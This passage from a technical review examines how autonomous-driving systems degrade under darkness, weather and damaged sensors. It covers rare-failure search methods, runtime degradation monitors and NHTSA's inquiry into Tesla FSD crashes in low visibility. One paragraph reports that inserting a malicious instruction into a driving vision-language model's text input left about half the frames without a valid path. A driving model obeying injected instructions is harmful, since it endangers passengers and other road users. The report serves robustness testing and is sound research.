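The training season seemed to affect how many changes it took for the success rate to drop. A transformer trained on five drives in winter snow succeeded in 98% of episodes after one change and 49% after two, whereas one trained on summer drives succeeded in only 65% after one. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that winter training protects best against single changes. This is doubtful, because only one of the environments listed for the BLIP-2 policy differs from a snowy rural day in a single factor, and it replaces cars with animals, which was one of the mildest changes in the study.

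Testing a system across a range of one factor shows how it performs only at the settings used for the other factors. For example, measuring performance as night fell on a rural road would not have predicted the effect of nightfall in the city, where darkness seemed to help.

### Darkness, weather and damaged sensors

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested conditions that vary in severity. Their system uses a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, to plan a path for the next three seconds from camera, lidar and radar data. They added artificial darkness, weather or blur at three strengths to recorded drives from the public nuScenes collection, with 5,689 frames for each type. For each frame, they measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's and whether it would have led to a collision. On clean data, the average error was 0.39 m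 and the collision rate was 0.14%.

| Condition | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.40 m, 0.14% | 0.91 m, 0.46% |
| Fog | 0.39 m, 0.14% | 0.41 m, 0.17% | 0.44 m, 0.21% |
| Snow | 0.40 m, 0.17% | 0.41 m, 0.17% | 0.43 m, 0.18% |
| Rain | 0.41 m, 0.17% | 0.40 m, 0.19% | 0.42 m, 0.19% |
| Excess brightness | 0.40 m, 0.15% | 0.40 m, 0.16% | 0.43 m, 0.16% |

A difference of 0.03 percentage points is only about two frames, so the small changes in collision rate mean little. Darkness had no effect up to the medium setting, but beyond it the error more than doubled and the collision rate tripled. Lidar does not need daylight, so its data were undamaged throughout, but this was evidently not enough to keep the system from planning much worse paths. The main results average the three strengths, which gives an unremarkable error of 0.57 m and collision rate of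 0.25% for darkness.

An average can also miss a failure completely. When Liao and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction into the text given to the model, the model produced no valid path for 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. The usual error and collision figures leave such frames out. Over the remaining frames, the error was 0.40 m and the collision rate was 0.10%, which is lower than on clean data. A tester who plotted only those two numbers would conclude that the attack had no effect. Liao and colleagues therefore add a penalty for invalid outputs to their scores.

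A more recent experiment damaged the camera and the lidar separately. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a driving network that estimates how reliable each part of the camera image and lidar scan is, and gives less weight to the unreliable parts. They drove it in CARLA on 36 routes, three times for each type of fault, and compared it with TransFuser, an established network that combines the two sensors without such estimates.

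| Damaged sensor | TransFuser, driving score | New network, driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The new network did better in all three cases. Part of the 8.5-point gain under lidar faults could be luck, because there were only three runs and their scores typically varied by five to seven points. The scores also mix faults of many strengths, so they can't show whether performance falls gradually as faults get stronger.

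Tao and colleagues covered increasing amounts of the sensor data with random dots and ellipses, from no damage to total damage, and measured the error in the planned path in each frame. With both sensors damaged and the reliability weighting switched off, the median error peaked at about 1.3 m when roughly half the data was damaged, and was lower when more was damaged. With the weighting on, it was about 0.3 m at the same point, though up to half of the frames could have had much larger errors. This is at least the third system in which medium severity did more harm than high severity, after the steering network in fog and the parking agent with noisy lidar.

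The team also tested faults stronger than any in training. Mud covered 5–30% of the camera image in training and an average of 59% in the tests. The blocked wedge of the lidar scan covered at most 25% in training and an average of 64% in the tests. At these strengths, the network's estimate of its own unreliability rose to 12 and 38 times the clean level, respectively. That is encouraging for a monitor that estimates severity, but it doesn't measure how well the car drove. When a sensor fails completely, the network can no longer identify which parts of the data are reliable, and Tao and colleagues recommend a separate health check or a fallback.

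### Ten scenes that fail one by one

A system's average failure rate can rise steadily with severity even if it fails suddenly in every scene. Suppose a tester runs ten scenes at whole-number fog severities from 0 to 10. System A handles scene 1 perfectly until the severity reaches 1, then fails it every time. It fails scene 2 from severity 2, scene 3 from severity 3, and so on. System B has no such thresholds and fails each scene with probability s/10 at severity s, so its expected failure rate across the ten scenes is the same as System A's.

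| Severity | System A, scene 3 | System A, scene 8 | System A, average | System B, every scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Both systems have the same average at every whole-number severity, and both would pass a rule that allows a loss of ten points per step. But if the fog thickens from severity 2 to 3 while a car with system A is in scene 3, the car goes from certain success to certain failure.

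The tester can tell the systems apart by repeating each scene. If every scene were run five times at severity 5, system A would either succeed in all five runs of a scene or fail in all five. System B would do the same in a given scene only one time in 16, and almost never in all ten scenes. Publishing the severity at which each scene first fails, along with the average, would also help. If the failures are spread out, as in system A, engineers can look for what the early ones have in common. If most scenes fail at nearly the same severity, the tester will see a sudden drop in the average.

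### The spacing of the steps

Testing at widely spaced settings can hide a sudden drop in performance or make a gradual decline look sudden. The RoboDriveVLM test used darkness settings of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the error grew by 0.51 m between the last two. It may have grown steeply but gradually, by about 0.05 m for each increase of 0.02, or it may have jumped at 0.75. Three settings are too few to tell which happened. Repeatedly halving the interval and testing again would show which, and this would be easy because the test only needs recorded frames.

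The labels on the axis can mislead too. The lidar's "mild", "medium" and "strong" snow stood for simulated snowfall rates of 0.20, 1.56 and 7.29, so the second step was about four times as large as the first. If a plot spaces these labels evenly, a decline that is steady in snowfall rate would appear to accelerate. Stretching the severity scale around a real drop makes it look gentle. A claim that performance falls by no more than B per step therefore means little unless the step has a physical unit, such as metres of visibility.

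### Scores from recorded drives

The tests by Sikar and Garcez and by Liao and colleagues were open-loop, so steering errors could not build up. For example, fog might make a network drift 5 cm to the right every second without correcting itself. In an open-loop test, each recorded image comes from a car in the middle of its lane, so the error one second ahead is always 5 cm. In a closed loop, the drift adds up, and a car with 0.668 m of room on each side, like the one in the steering study, leaves its lane after about 13 seconds. If slightly thicker fog stops the network from correcting drift that it corrected before, the open-loop error may barely change while the outcome changes from a normal drive to a crash.

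Short closed-loop tests can also miss this. The VISTA episodes lasted 6.7 seconds (200 steps at 30 steps per second), and the car in this example would have drifted only 33 cm in that time.

Open-loop scores can also show a drop in performance that does not occur when the network is driving. A network that plans a poor path in one frame and a good one in the next may drive acceptably, because the car barely moves before the second plan replaces the first. If fog makes such isolated errors much more common, the average error will rise sharply even though the car stays in its lane.

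### What pretraining changes

The VISTA results are good evidence that pretrained features help a policy handle conditions missing from its own training drives. In changed environments, the same type of small network succeeded in 57% of episodes when it learned from raw images, and in 84% to 88% when it used features from the three foundation models. The three models were developed separately and all produced a large gain, so a lucky choice of model is unlikely to explain the improvement.

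The gain came with slower decisions. The BLIP-2 policy needed about 2.4 seconds for each one, and in that time a car at 20 m/s covers about 47 m, more than the 43.3 m stopping distance in the earlier braking example. The delay did not matter in simulation, because the policy could decide at every time step however long it took to compute. The DINO policy took about 40 milliseconds per decision and scored only a few points lower than BLIP-2, so it is a more realistic candidate for a car.

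The nuScenes comparison points in the same direction, but less clearly. Under six kinds of sensor corruption, each averaged over three strengths, the collision rate of UniAD, which has no language model, rose from 0.13% to between 0.35% and 1.18%. Liao and colleagues also rebuilt DriveVLM, an earlier design based on a vision-language model, and their version's rate rose from 0.29% to between 0.38% and 0.50%. DriveVLM's rate rose much less, but it was more than twice UniAD's before corruption, and UniAD still collided less often in darkness. Comparing only the relative increase favours systems that already perform poorly in good conditions.

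It is less clear that pretraining makes the decline gradual. BLIP-2, CLIP and DINO learned from very large image collections, which probably contain plenty of city streets, rain and night scenes. These conditions were new to the small network that steered, but perhaps not to the model that processed the images. Pretraining may therefore widen the range of familiar conditions without preventing a sudden failure outside it. In the darkness results, the system behaved almost normally until the last step, which fits this explanation but also fits a steep, smooth decline.

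Robot arms are a useful comparison because researchers have tested several pretrained policies for them on the same scale. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven such policies through simulated household tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, with 200 runs at each strength. When they added motion blur to the camera image, the success rate of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 92.5% without blur to 56%, 26.5% and 2% as the blur grew. UniVLA fell from 79% without blur to 4% at the mildest blur. TBD-VLA fell from 95.5% to about 65% at the mildest blur and stayed near that level at the two stronger ones. All of these policies rely on large pretrained models, so pretraining alone does not determine whether performance falls gradually or suddenly.

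Part of the first drop in these figures may come from the test itself. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 97% of undisturbed runs, but in only 74% or 75% with the mildest image noise, compression, shadow or change in brightness. It is odd that four very slight disturbances all lowered success by about 23 points, and that much stronger shadow and brightness changes lowered it no further. Some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs may be responsible. UniVLA's collapse under mild blur is too large to explain this way, because UniVLA still succeeded in about half of its runs under most other mild disturbances.

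For cars, the most informative experiment would test a pretrained policy in closed-loop driving at finely spaced severities of one condition, repeat every scene several times, and record the severity at which the policy first fails in each scene. None of these teams has combined all of these steps. Mallak and Maalouf come closest in closed-loop driving, and they name finer, possibly continuous factors and tests on real roads as the next steps.

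## Whether directed search can find sudden failures before the road does

When tests are evenly spaced, most runs cover conditions the car handles well. Directed search uses earlier results or knowledge of what makes driving dangerous to favour scenarios that are likely to end badly. Some methods estimate how probable a failure is, while others only look for an example of one.

The alternative is random sampling, in which the tester draws scenarios with the same frequencies as in traffic and counts the failures. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the relative error of this estimate as √((1 − p)/(Np)) for N runs and a failure probability of p. If p is one in a million, getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. A thousand simulators running one-minute tests would need 69 days.

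### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by the scenario's probability on the road divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a car crashes only when another car cuts in sharply. A sharp cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000, and one in ten ends in a crash, so the crash probability is one in a million per trip. The tester puts a sharp cut-in into half of the runs. About 5% of runs then end in a crash, and 1,900 runs are enough to measure that share to within 10% of its true value. To correct for the added cut-ins, the tester weights each crash by 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.00002 gives the original probability of one in a million.

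The estimate is correct on average as long as the tests can produce every crash that could happen on the road, but a tester normally makes only one estimate, which can be far off. Suppose the same car also crashes on one in ten trips with a torn tyre on the road, and torn tyres are as rare as sharp cut-ins. The true crash probability is then two in a million. The tester doesn't know about the tyres and leaves them at their natural frequency. About 999 times in 1,000, the 1,900 runs will contain no tyre crash, and the estimate will be half the true value. Otherwise, a single tyre crash with a weight of almost 2 will raise the estimate to about one in 1,000.

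Long scenarios can also require far more runs, because they contain many decisions by other road users and a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all the decisions the tester has altered. If each altered decision raised the number of runs needed by 10%, altering 100 of them would raise it almost 14,000-fold.

### Training other cars to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) altered only a few of the surrounding cars' decisions. In their simulations, these cars normally follow models fitted to recordings of human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. They then weighted each crash as above.

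They trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Crashes were so rare that almost none of the training data was useful for learning about them. The team therefore removed the time steps at which nothing the other cars did would noticeably change the risk of a crash, and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment, where the only aim was to make the tested car crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

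| Test | Plain random runs needed | Directed runs needed | Speed-up, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

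These runs give a margin of error of 30% at 90% confidence, or a relative error of about 18% in Zuev's formula. On the two-lane motorway, about one directed run in 310 ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million under natural traffic. Directed search made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but it reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of only about 2,000 because the weights were uneven.

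The speed-up of about 2,000 is good evidence that the method works for collisions caused by traffic. The track figures need more caution. Even with directed traffic, the full driver models would have required thousands of laps, so the team replaced them with simpler ones. The tested car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, was real, but the other cars were virtual. The Lincoln received their positions by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them.

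The experiments varied only the traffic and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather later, which would require large amounts of data on natural conditions. The method might still miss a perception failure in fog, because it identifies dangerous moments using a model of how cars move. If a shadow made the tested car swerve on a clear road, that model would probably classify the moments beforehand as harmless, and the test would produce such crashes no faster than plain sampling.

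### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a series of more common events. Zuev describes it for buildings in earthquakes, among other uses. For a car, with 1,000 scenarios per stage, it could work like this:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and record the smallest gap between the car and anything else in each.
2. Keep the 100 scenarios with the smallest gaps. If all of these are below 8 m, the probability of a gap below 8 m is about one in ten.
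3. Make nine small changes in succession to each of the 100 scenarios, and reject any change that takes the gap back above 8 m. A further acceptance rule keeps ordinary scenarios more common than unusual ones, in the same proportions as on the road. This gives 1,000 scenarios below 8 m.
4. Keep the closest 100 again. If they are all below 5 m, the probability of a gap below 5 m is about one in 100. Continue until at least a tenth of the scenarios in a stage are crashes.

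Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes five thresholds. The first stage needs 1,000 runs and each of the five later stages needs 900 new ones, so the total is 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs.

The result is less precise than the one from 100 million random runs. If the scenarios within a stage were independent, the relative error would be √(6 × 0.9/100), or 23%. In practice it is larger, because each scenario is a slightly altered copy of another. Reducing the error to 10% would take at least 29,700 runs, still about 3,400 times fewer than random sampling needs. In Zuev's example, failure meant two random numbers adding up to more than 9, which has a probability of one in ten billion. With 9,100 samples, subset simulation overestimated that probability by 58%.

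Companies already use such techniques on cars. *From Research to Practice*, a 2026 review of driving-system testing, describes a study that learned a distribution of traffic scenarios from real data and used subset simulation to generate increasingly dangerous ones. Practitioners told the reviewers that they used similar methods but found them hard to apply when scenarios had many variables.

### Looking for the likeliest crash

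Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure, but it doesn't estimate how probable failure is. It looks for the most probable sequence because a search can nearly always find an improbable one. For instance, an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driving system to avoid a collision.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) developed the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At each time step, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a change in another vehicle's movement, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. The algorithm receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise, it receives a penalty proportional to how far the run was from a failure.

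Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is higher for more likely crashes. If a pedestrian causes a crash by speeding up slightly in three consecutive steps, each with a probability of 0.2, the logarithms sum to −4.8. A crash caused by one sudden leap with a probability of one in a million would score −13.8. The search therefore favours the first crash, which is also more useful to an engineer.

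A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for a scenario in which only one fails. A developer could use it after each software update to look for dangers that the previous version handled but the new one does not. It would not restore the safety record that sceptics say an update erases, because such searches generally cannot prove the absence of failures, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

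A search tends to return to a weakness it has already found. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original adaptive stress testing method often found unavoidable crashes and repeated the same types. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a wider variety. Many crashes from one search may therefore come from the same weakness.

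### Bad trajectories behind good averages

In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) show that a search can find poor results that an average hides. They studied two standard control problems: holding a pendulum upright, and swinging up a pole on a moving cart and keeping it upright. For each, they trained a deep network, then copied its behaviour into a much smaller network and into short formulas. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies its best candidates, to look for the starting states that led to the worst results.

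One deep network scored an average of 761 on the cart problem over 100 random runs, with a standard deviation of 18. The search found a starting state from which the same network, in the same simulator, scored about −396,000. The search used longer runs, did not stop them when the cart left its track, and added a penalty for speed, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, the 100 random runs gave no sign that such a trajectory existed. The simulator's time step was half the one used in training, and when the search used the training time step, it found nothing nearly as bad for this network.

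The formulas did worse. For one of them, the team proved that the pendulum could keep moving forever without settling upright, even in the simulator used for training. The proof used interval arithmetic, so rounding errors can't explain the result. This counts against the idea that a simple controller is automatically a safer fallback, although these formulas were compressed copies of a network and weren't designed as fallbacks.

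Cyranka and colleagues did not estimate how often a controller would meet the bad starting states, and neither problem involves a camera. Their search also had the advantage of a penalty that grew steadily as the behaviour got worse, and a car tester may not have one.

### When the score gives no warning

Subset simulation needs a score that worsens as failure approaches, and adaptive stress testing is much faster with one. But the score may not change before a sudden failure.

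Suppose one car is following another, and only the front car's braking, b, and the strength of the glare, g, vary. They are independent and normally distributed, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. As long as the camera network detects the front car, the smallest gap between the cars is 20 × (1 − b/5.2) metres, whatever the glare. Above g = 4.26, the network fails to detect the front car and the cars collide.

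| Braking, b | Glare, g | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 m |
| 2.6 | 0 | 10 m |
| 5.2 | 0 | 0 m (crash) |
| 0 | 4.2 | 20 m |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0 m (crash) |

Braking hard enough to cause a crash has a probability of one in ten million, and glare strong enough to cause one has a probability of one in 100,000, so glare causes 99% of crashes.

Subset simulation ranks the scenarios by gap, so at each stage it keeps those with the hardest braking, regardless of glare. After 6,400 runs, its estimate of the crash probability is about one in ten million, 100 times too low. The chance that any of its runs reaches the dangerous glare is at most about 6%. If none does, the tester gets no warning, because the final stage contains plenty of crashes and the calculated error is only about 25%.

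Plain random sampling does better here. By the rule for failure-free tests, 300,000 random runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one glare crash, and a thousand simulators could finish them in five hours. Zuev notes that engineers often use plain sampling to check other methods. That check seems essential for a learned driving system, although it only works for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

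*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a less artificial example, in which a simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the easy version, the penalty for a run without a crash was smaller if the pedestrian ended up closer to the car. In two harder versions, the penalty was the same at any distance.

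In the harder versions, a crash also required unlikely events, but the reward penalised every unlikely event the search chose. This steered the search towards ordinary behaviour and away from the crash. Two established methods, tree search and deep reinforcement learning, failed to find crashes in scenarios of this kind.

### Giving the search something to follow

One remedy is to use a score from inside the network, such as its confidence that there is a car ahead. If that confidence fell steadily with glare, subset simulation could use it to reach the one-in-100,000 failure in about 4,600 runs. But if confidence stayed at 95% until the car disappeared from the output, the new score would be as flat as the old one. An outside tester also may not have access to the network's confidence score.

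Newer scores based on the surroundings have a similar limit. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still lists sparse rewards as a problem for reinforcement learning in driving, and proposes risk fields, which describe how danger varies around the car, as more continuous guidance. A risk field that depends on distances and speeds would help the search find a dangerous cut-in, but it would not show that the camera was about to stop detecting the car in front.

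Another remedy is to search from several starting points, so that the runs don't all go to one weakness. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with a form of importance sampling for systems that can fail in several separate ways. With ten factors, 20 starting points would cover both extremes of each factor, but covering every combination of extremes for any three factors would take 960. If the failure occurs at middling values, as it did for one steering network in fog and low sun, starting from the extremes may not help.

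Testers can also keep some random exploration in the search. Koren and Kochenderfer used an algorithm called go-explore, which stores the points it has reached, returns to them and tries new actions from there. It favours points it has seldom visited, so it can make progress without a useful reward. They report that it found crashes where the two established methods had not. Their simulation lasted at most 100 steps, with six numbers to choose at each step, so the search was far smaller than one for a city street with many road users would be.

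When Feng and colleagues let their network collect its own training data, it could miss a dangerous move and never try it again. The resulting tests underestimated the crash rate, so they switched to a fixed exploration rule that chose the dangerous move with 1% probability and otherwise followed natural traffic.

A directed search that uses natural traffic for half its runs will find any simulated failure at least half as fast as plain sampling. If the failure gives no warning, the search may be no faster than that. At that speed, finding a one-in-a-million failure with 95% probability would take about six million runs, or four days on a thousand simulators. A one-in-a-billion failure would take more than 11 years.

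### From the simulator to the road

A search can only estimate how often a simulated car fails in simulated traffic, and estimates for rare failures are very sensitive to errors in the simulation. In the example with braking and glare, if both vary 10% more on the road than in the simulator, the probability of a glare crash is about five times the estimate, and that of a braking crash about 11 times. An error too small to matter for ordinary driving can make the estimate badly wrong, and the effect grows as failures become rarer.

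Simulated physics can have a similar effect. Cyranka and colleagues tested a published formula that controlled the pendulum about as well as the deep network in the original simulator, with average scores of −150 and −149 (0 is perfect). They then changed only the numerical method that calculates the pendulum's motion, keeping the time step the same. The formula's average fell to −703, while the deep network's rose slightly to −138. A tester who used only one of these simulators could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about the formula.

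More accurate simulators usually run more slowly, so a search can try fewer scenarios. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) developed an algorithm that learns from several simulators of different accuracy and tracks how much data supports what it has learned. This could let a tester search mostly in a fast simulator and save the slow one for promising cases. They demonstrated it in a grid world where an opponent tries to intercept the tested system, so its value for camera images and real traffic is still unclear.

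Engineers can check a single crash more easily than a probability. If a search finds that a certain cut-in causes a collision, they can recreate it on a test track with virtual traffic, as Feng and colleagues did, and a few runs will probably show whether the real car fails too. Confirming on the track that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about three million runs without a failure.

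## Whether the system notices its own decline in time

A runtime monitor can detect every patch of fog and still be useless if it detects them too late. Suppose visibility suddenly drops to a distance D, and a stationary obstacle stands right at that limit. The monitor takes time t₁ to detect the drop and raise an alert, and the driver or fallback takes time t₂ to start braking. From speed v, with braking rate a, the car avoids the obstacle only if

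v(t₁ + t₂) + v²/2a ≤ D.

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs 180 m to stop if its monitor takes 1 s to alert the driver and the driver takes another 2.5 s to start braking at 6 m/s². It covers 30 m before the alert, 75 m between the alert and braking, and 75 m while braking. If visibility is 100 m, the car hits the obstacle at full speed, because it travels 105 m before the driver brakes. The highest speed from which it can stop within 100 m is about 19.5 m/s.

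| Time the monitor needs | Distance needed at 30 m/s | Highest speed at 100 m of visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 150 m | 22.7 m/s (82 km/h) |
| 1 s | 180 m | 19.5 m/s (70 km/h) |
| 3 s | 240 m | 14.8 m/s (53 km/h) |
| 5 s | 300 m | 11.8 m/s (42 km/h) |

Even a monitor that detected the decline instantly wouldn't make 30 m/s safe here, because the driver's response and the braking alone take 150 m. With a monitor that takes one second to detect the decline, an automatic fallback that brakes within 0.5 s would allow 26.8 m/s.

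The sum is sometimes pessimistic. A car may detect a fog bank from far away and slow down before reaching it, but low sun after a bend comes without warning. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road may also brake without an alert. The alert matters most when the driver has stopped watching or assumes the car can see further than they can.

### Tesla's monitor and nine crashes

The fullest public record of such a monitor on the road is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system as part of that change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

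In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA first described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had counted nine crashes and narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

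In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, again with late or missing alerts. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving network and the monitor therefore failed at the same time. If both depend on the same camera images, this is a common-cause failure, the kind that undermines two-channel designs.

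Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert may affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla apparently does not claim any effect on the other six. Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

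NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, the case covers 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency has to take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA was also examining whether six more crashes were related.

NHTSA found that alerts were absent or late in particular crashes, but a defect in the monitor is still only alleged. The crash reports can't show how often the monitor misses glare or fog, because they leave out cases where a timely alert prevented a crash. NHTSA also suspects that such crashes are under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. Still, if a monitor misses ordinary glare even occasionally, showing that it works takes far better evidence than a statement that it exists.

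### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA requested roughly that evidence on 2 July 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests, and several correspond to terms in the timing condition.

| What NHTSA requested | Why it matters for timing |
|---|---|
| Time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | First part of the monitor's delay |
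| Time from first detection to an alert | Second part of the monitor's delay |
| Time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | Delay before a handover can begin |
| Time from the alert to disengagement | Time the driver has to take over |
| Any braking or steering at or before disengagement | Speed the driver inherits |
| Greatest distance for detecting and for classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Distance still visible, D |
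| Studies of driver reaction times | Driver's response |

NHTSA asked for the time intervals separately for each condition and severity. It also asked which conditions, if any, the system cannot recognise, and how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash.

With such figures, an engineer could check the timing condition directly. Suppose, for illustration, that FSD needed 2 s to recognise thick fog and another 0.5 s to raise an alert, and that it could detect a stationary car in that fog at 120 m. If the driver then took 2.5 s to react, a car travelling at 25 m/s would cover 125 m before braking began, so it would hit the stationary car first. The car could meet the condition only at 18.4 m/s (66 km/h) or less. The maker would then have to make FSD slow down or make the monitor faster.

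Verifying that a system notices its own decline in time requires measuring its slowest detections, not just its average. If a monitor takes 1 s to recognise fog on 99 occasions out of 100 and 10 s on the other, its average is 1.09 s, but on the slow occasion a car at 30 m/s travels 300 m before the alert. The rarer these slow detections are, the more trials it takes to find them.

How quickly the driver responds also depends partly on the manufacturer. NHTSA asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla had tested how this affected drivers' ability to respond. It also asked whether 15 public statements, including Tesla's post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", matched what the system can do. A driver who believes that post has less reason to react to fog. If the driver takes 5 s to respond instead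 of 2.5 s, the car in the first example needs 255 m instead of 180 m.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Neither a reply nor any further step by NHTSA in this case appears to be public, though Tesla may still have replied. In a separate inquiry into its Cybercab robotaxi, Tesla asked NHTSA to treat its entire response as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relays a report by Electrek. If Tesla did the same here, NHTSA could receive the detection times without the public seeing them.

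### Missed alarms and false alarms

A maker can reduce missed alarms by making the monitor more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives each camera image a fog score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 on clear roads and on 2 in dangerous fog. One image in 100 is taken in dangerous fog.

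| Threshold | Foggy checks missed | Clear checks that give an alert | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.13% | 54% |

At the middle threshold, the monitor misses half of the foggy checks, and more than four in five alerts are still false because clear roads are 99 times as common as foggy ones. Drivers who keep getting false alerts may start to ignore them and respond more slowly to genuine ones.

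Averaging four scores with independent errors, with the threshold still at 1, cuts both error rates from 16% to 2.3% but delays the alert by 0.3 s at ten checks per second. The gain would be smaller in practice because images taken a tenth of a second apart tend to share errors. A maker can therefore advertise a low false-alarm rate, a low miss rate or a quick alert, but each figure means little without the other two.

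NHTSA requested the counts needed to judge this trade-off for two versions of Tesla's monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct silences, along with the thresholds and the amount of fog, glare and dust in the training data. It also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether any had led to more misses.

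### Scoring the quality of the image

Some researchers have the monitor adjust the driving system continuously instead of raising an all-or-nothing alarm. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), by Kees, Hoemann and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes work on a pedestrian detector that becomes more cautious as the image gets worse. They reason that a missed pedestrian is usually worse than an imaginary one and harder to catch, because a second sensor can check a reported pedestrian but nothing prompts it to check for one the camera missed.

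Kees and colleagues' monitor reduces each image to a list of simple properties, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A normalizing flow, a network that learns how probable different inputs are, then calculates how typical this combination is of the training images. They trained the flow on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 images from American roads, and they call an image good if its properties are common in that collection.

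A detector gives every possible pedestrian a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. The team linked that threshold to the image's log-likelihood L, the flow's measure of how typical it is:

threshold = ½ + ½ tanh(0.15(L − 33)), with a maximum of 0.7.

For a typical image, the detector reports only pedestrians scored above 0.7 when L is 36 or more. The threshold falls to 0.5 at L = 33 and to about 0.08 at L = 25, where the detector reports almost anything that might be a person. Lowering the threshold requires no driver or handover, which removes most of the response time from the timing condition.

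The team measured recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision, the share of reported pedestrians that are real. Both are averages per image.

| Detector | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed threshold | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

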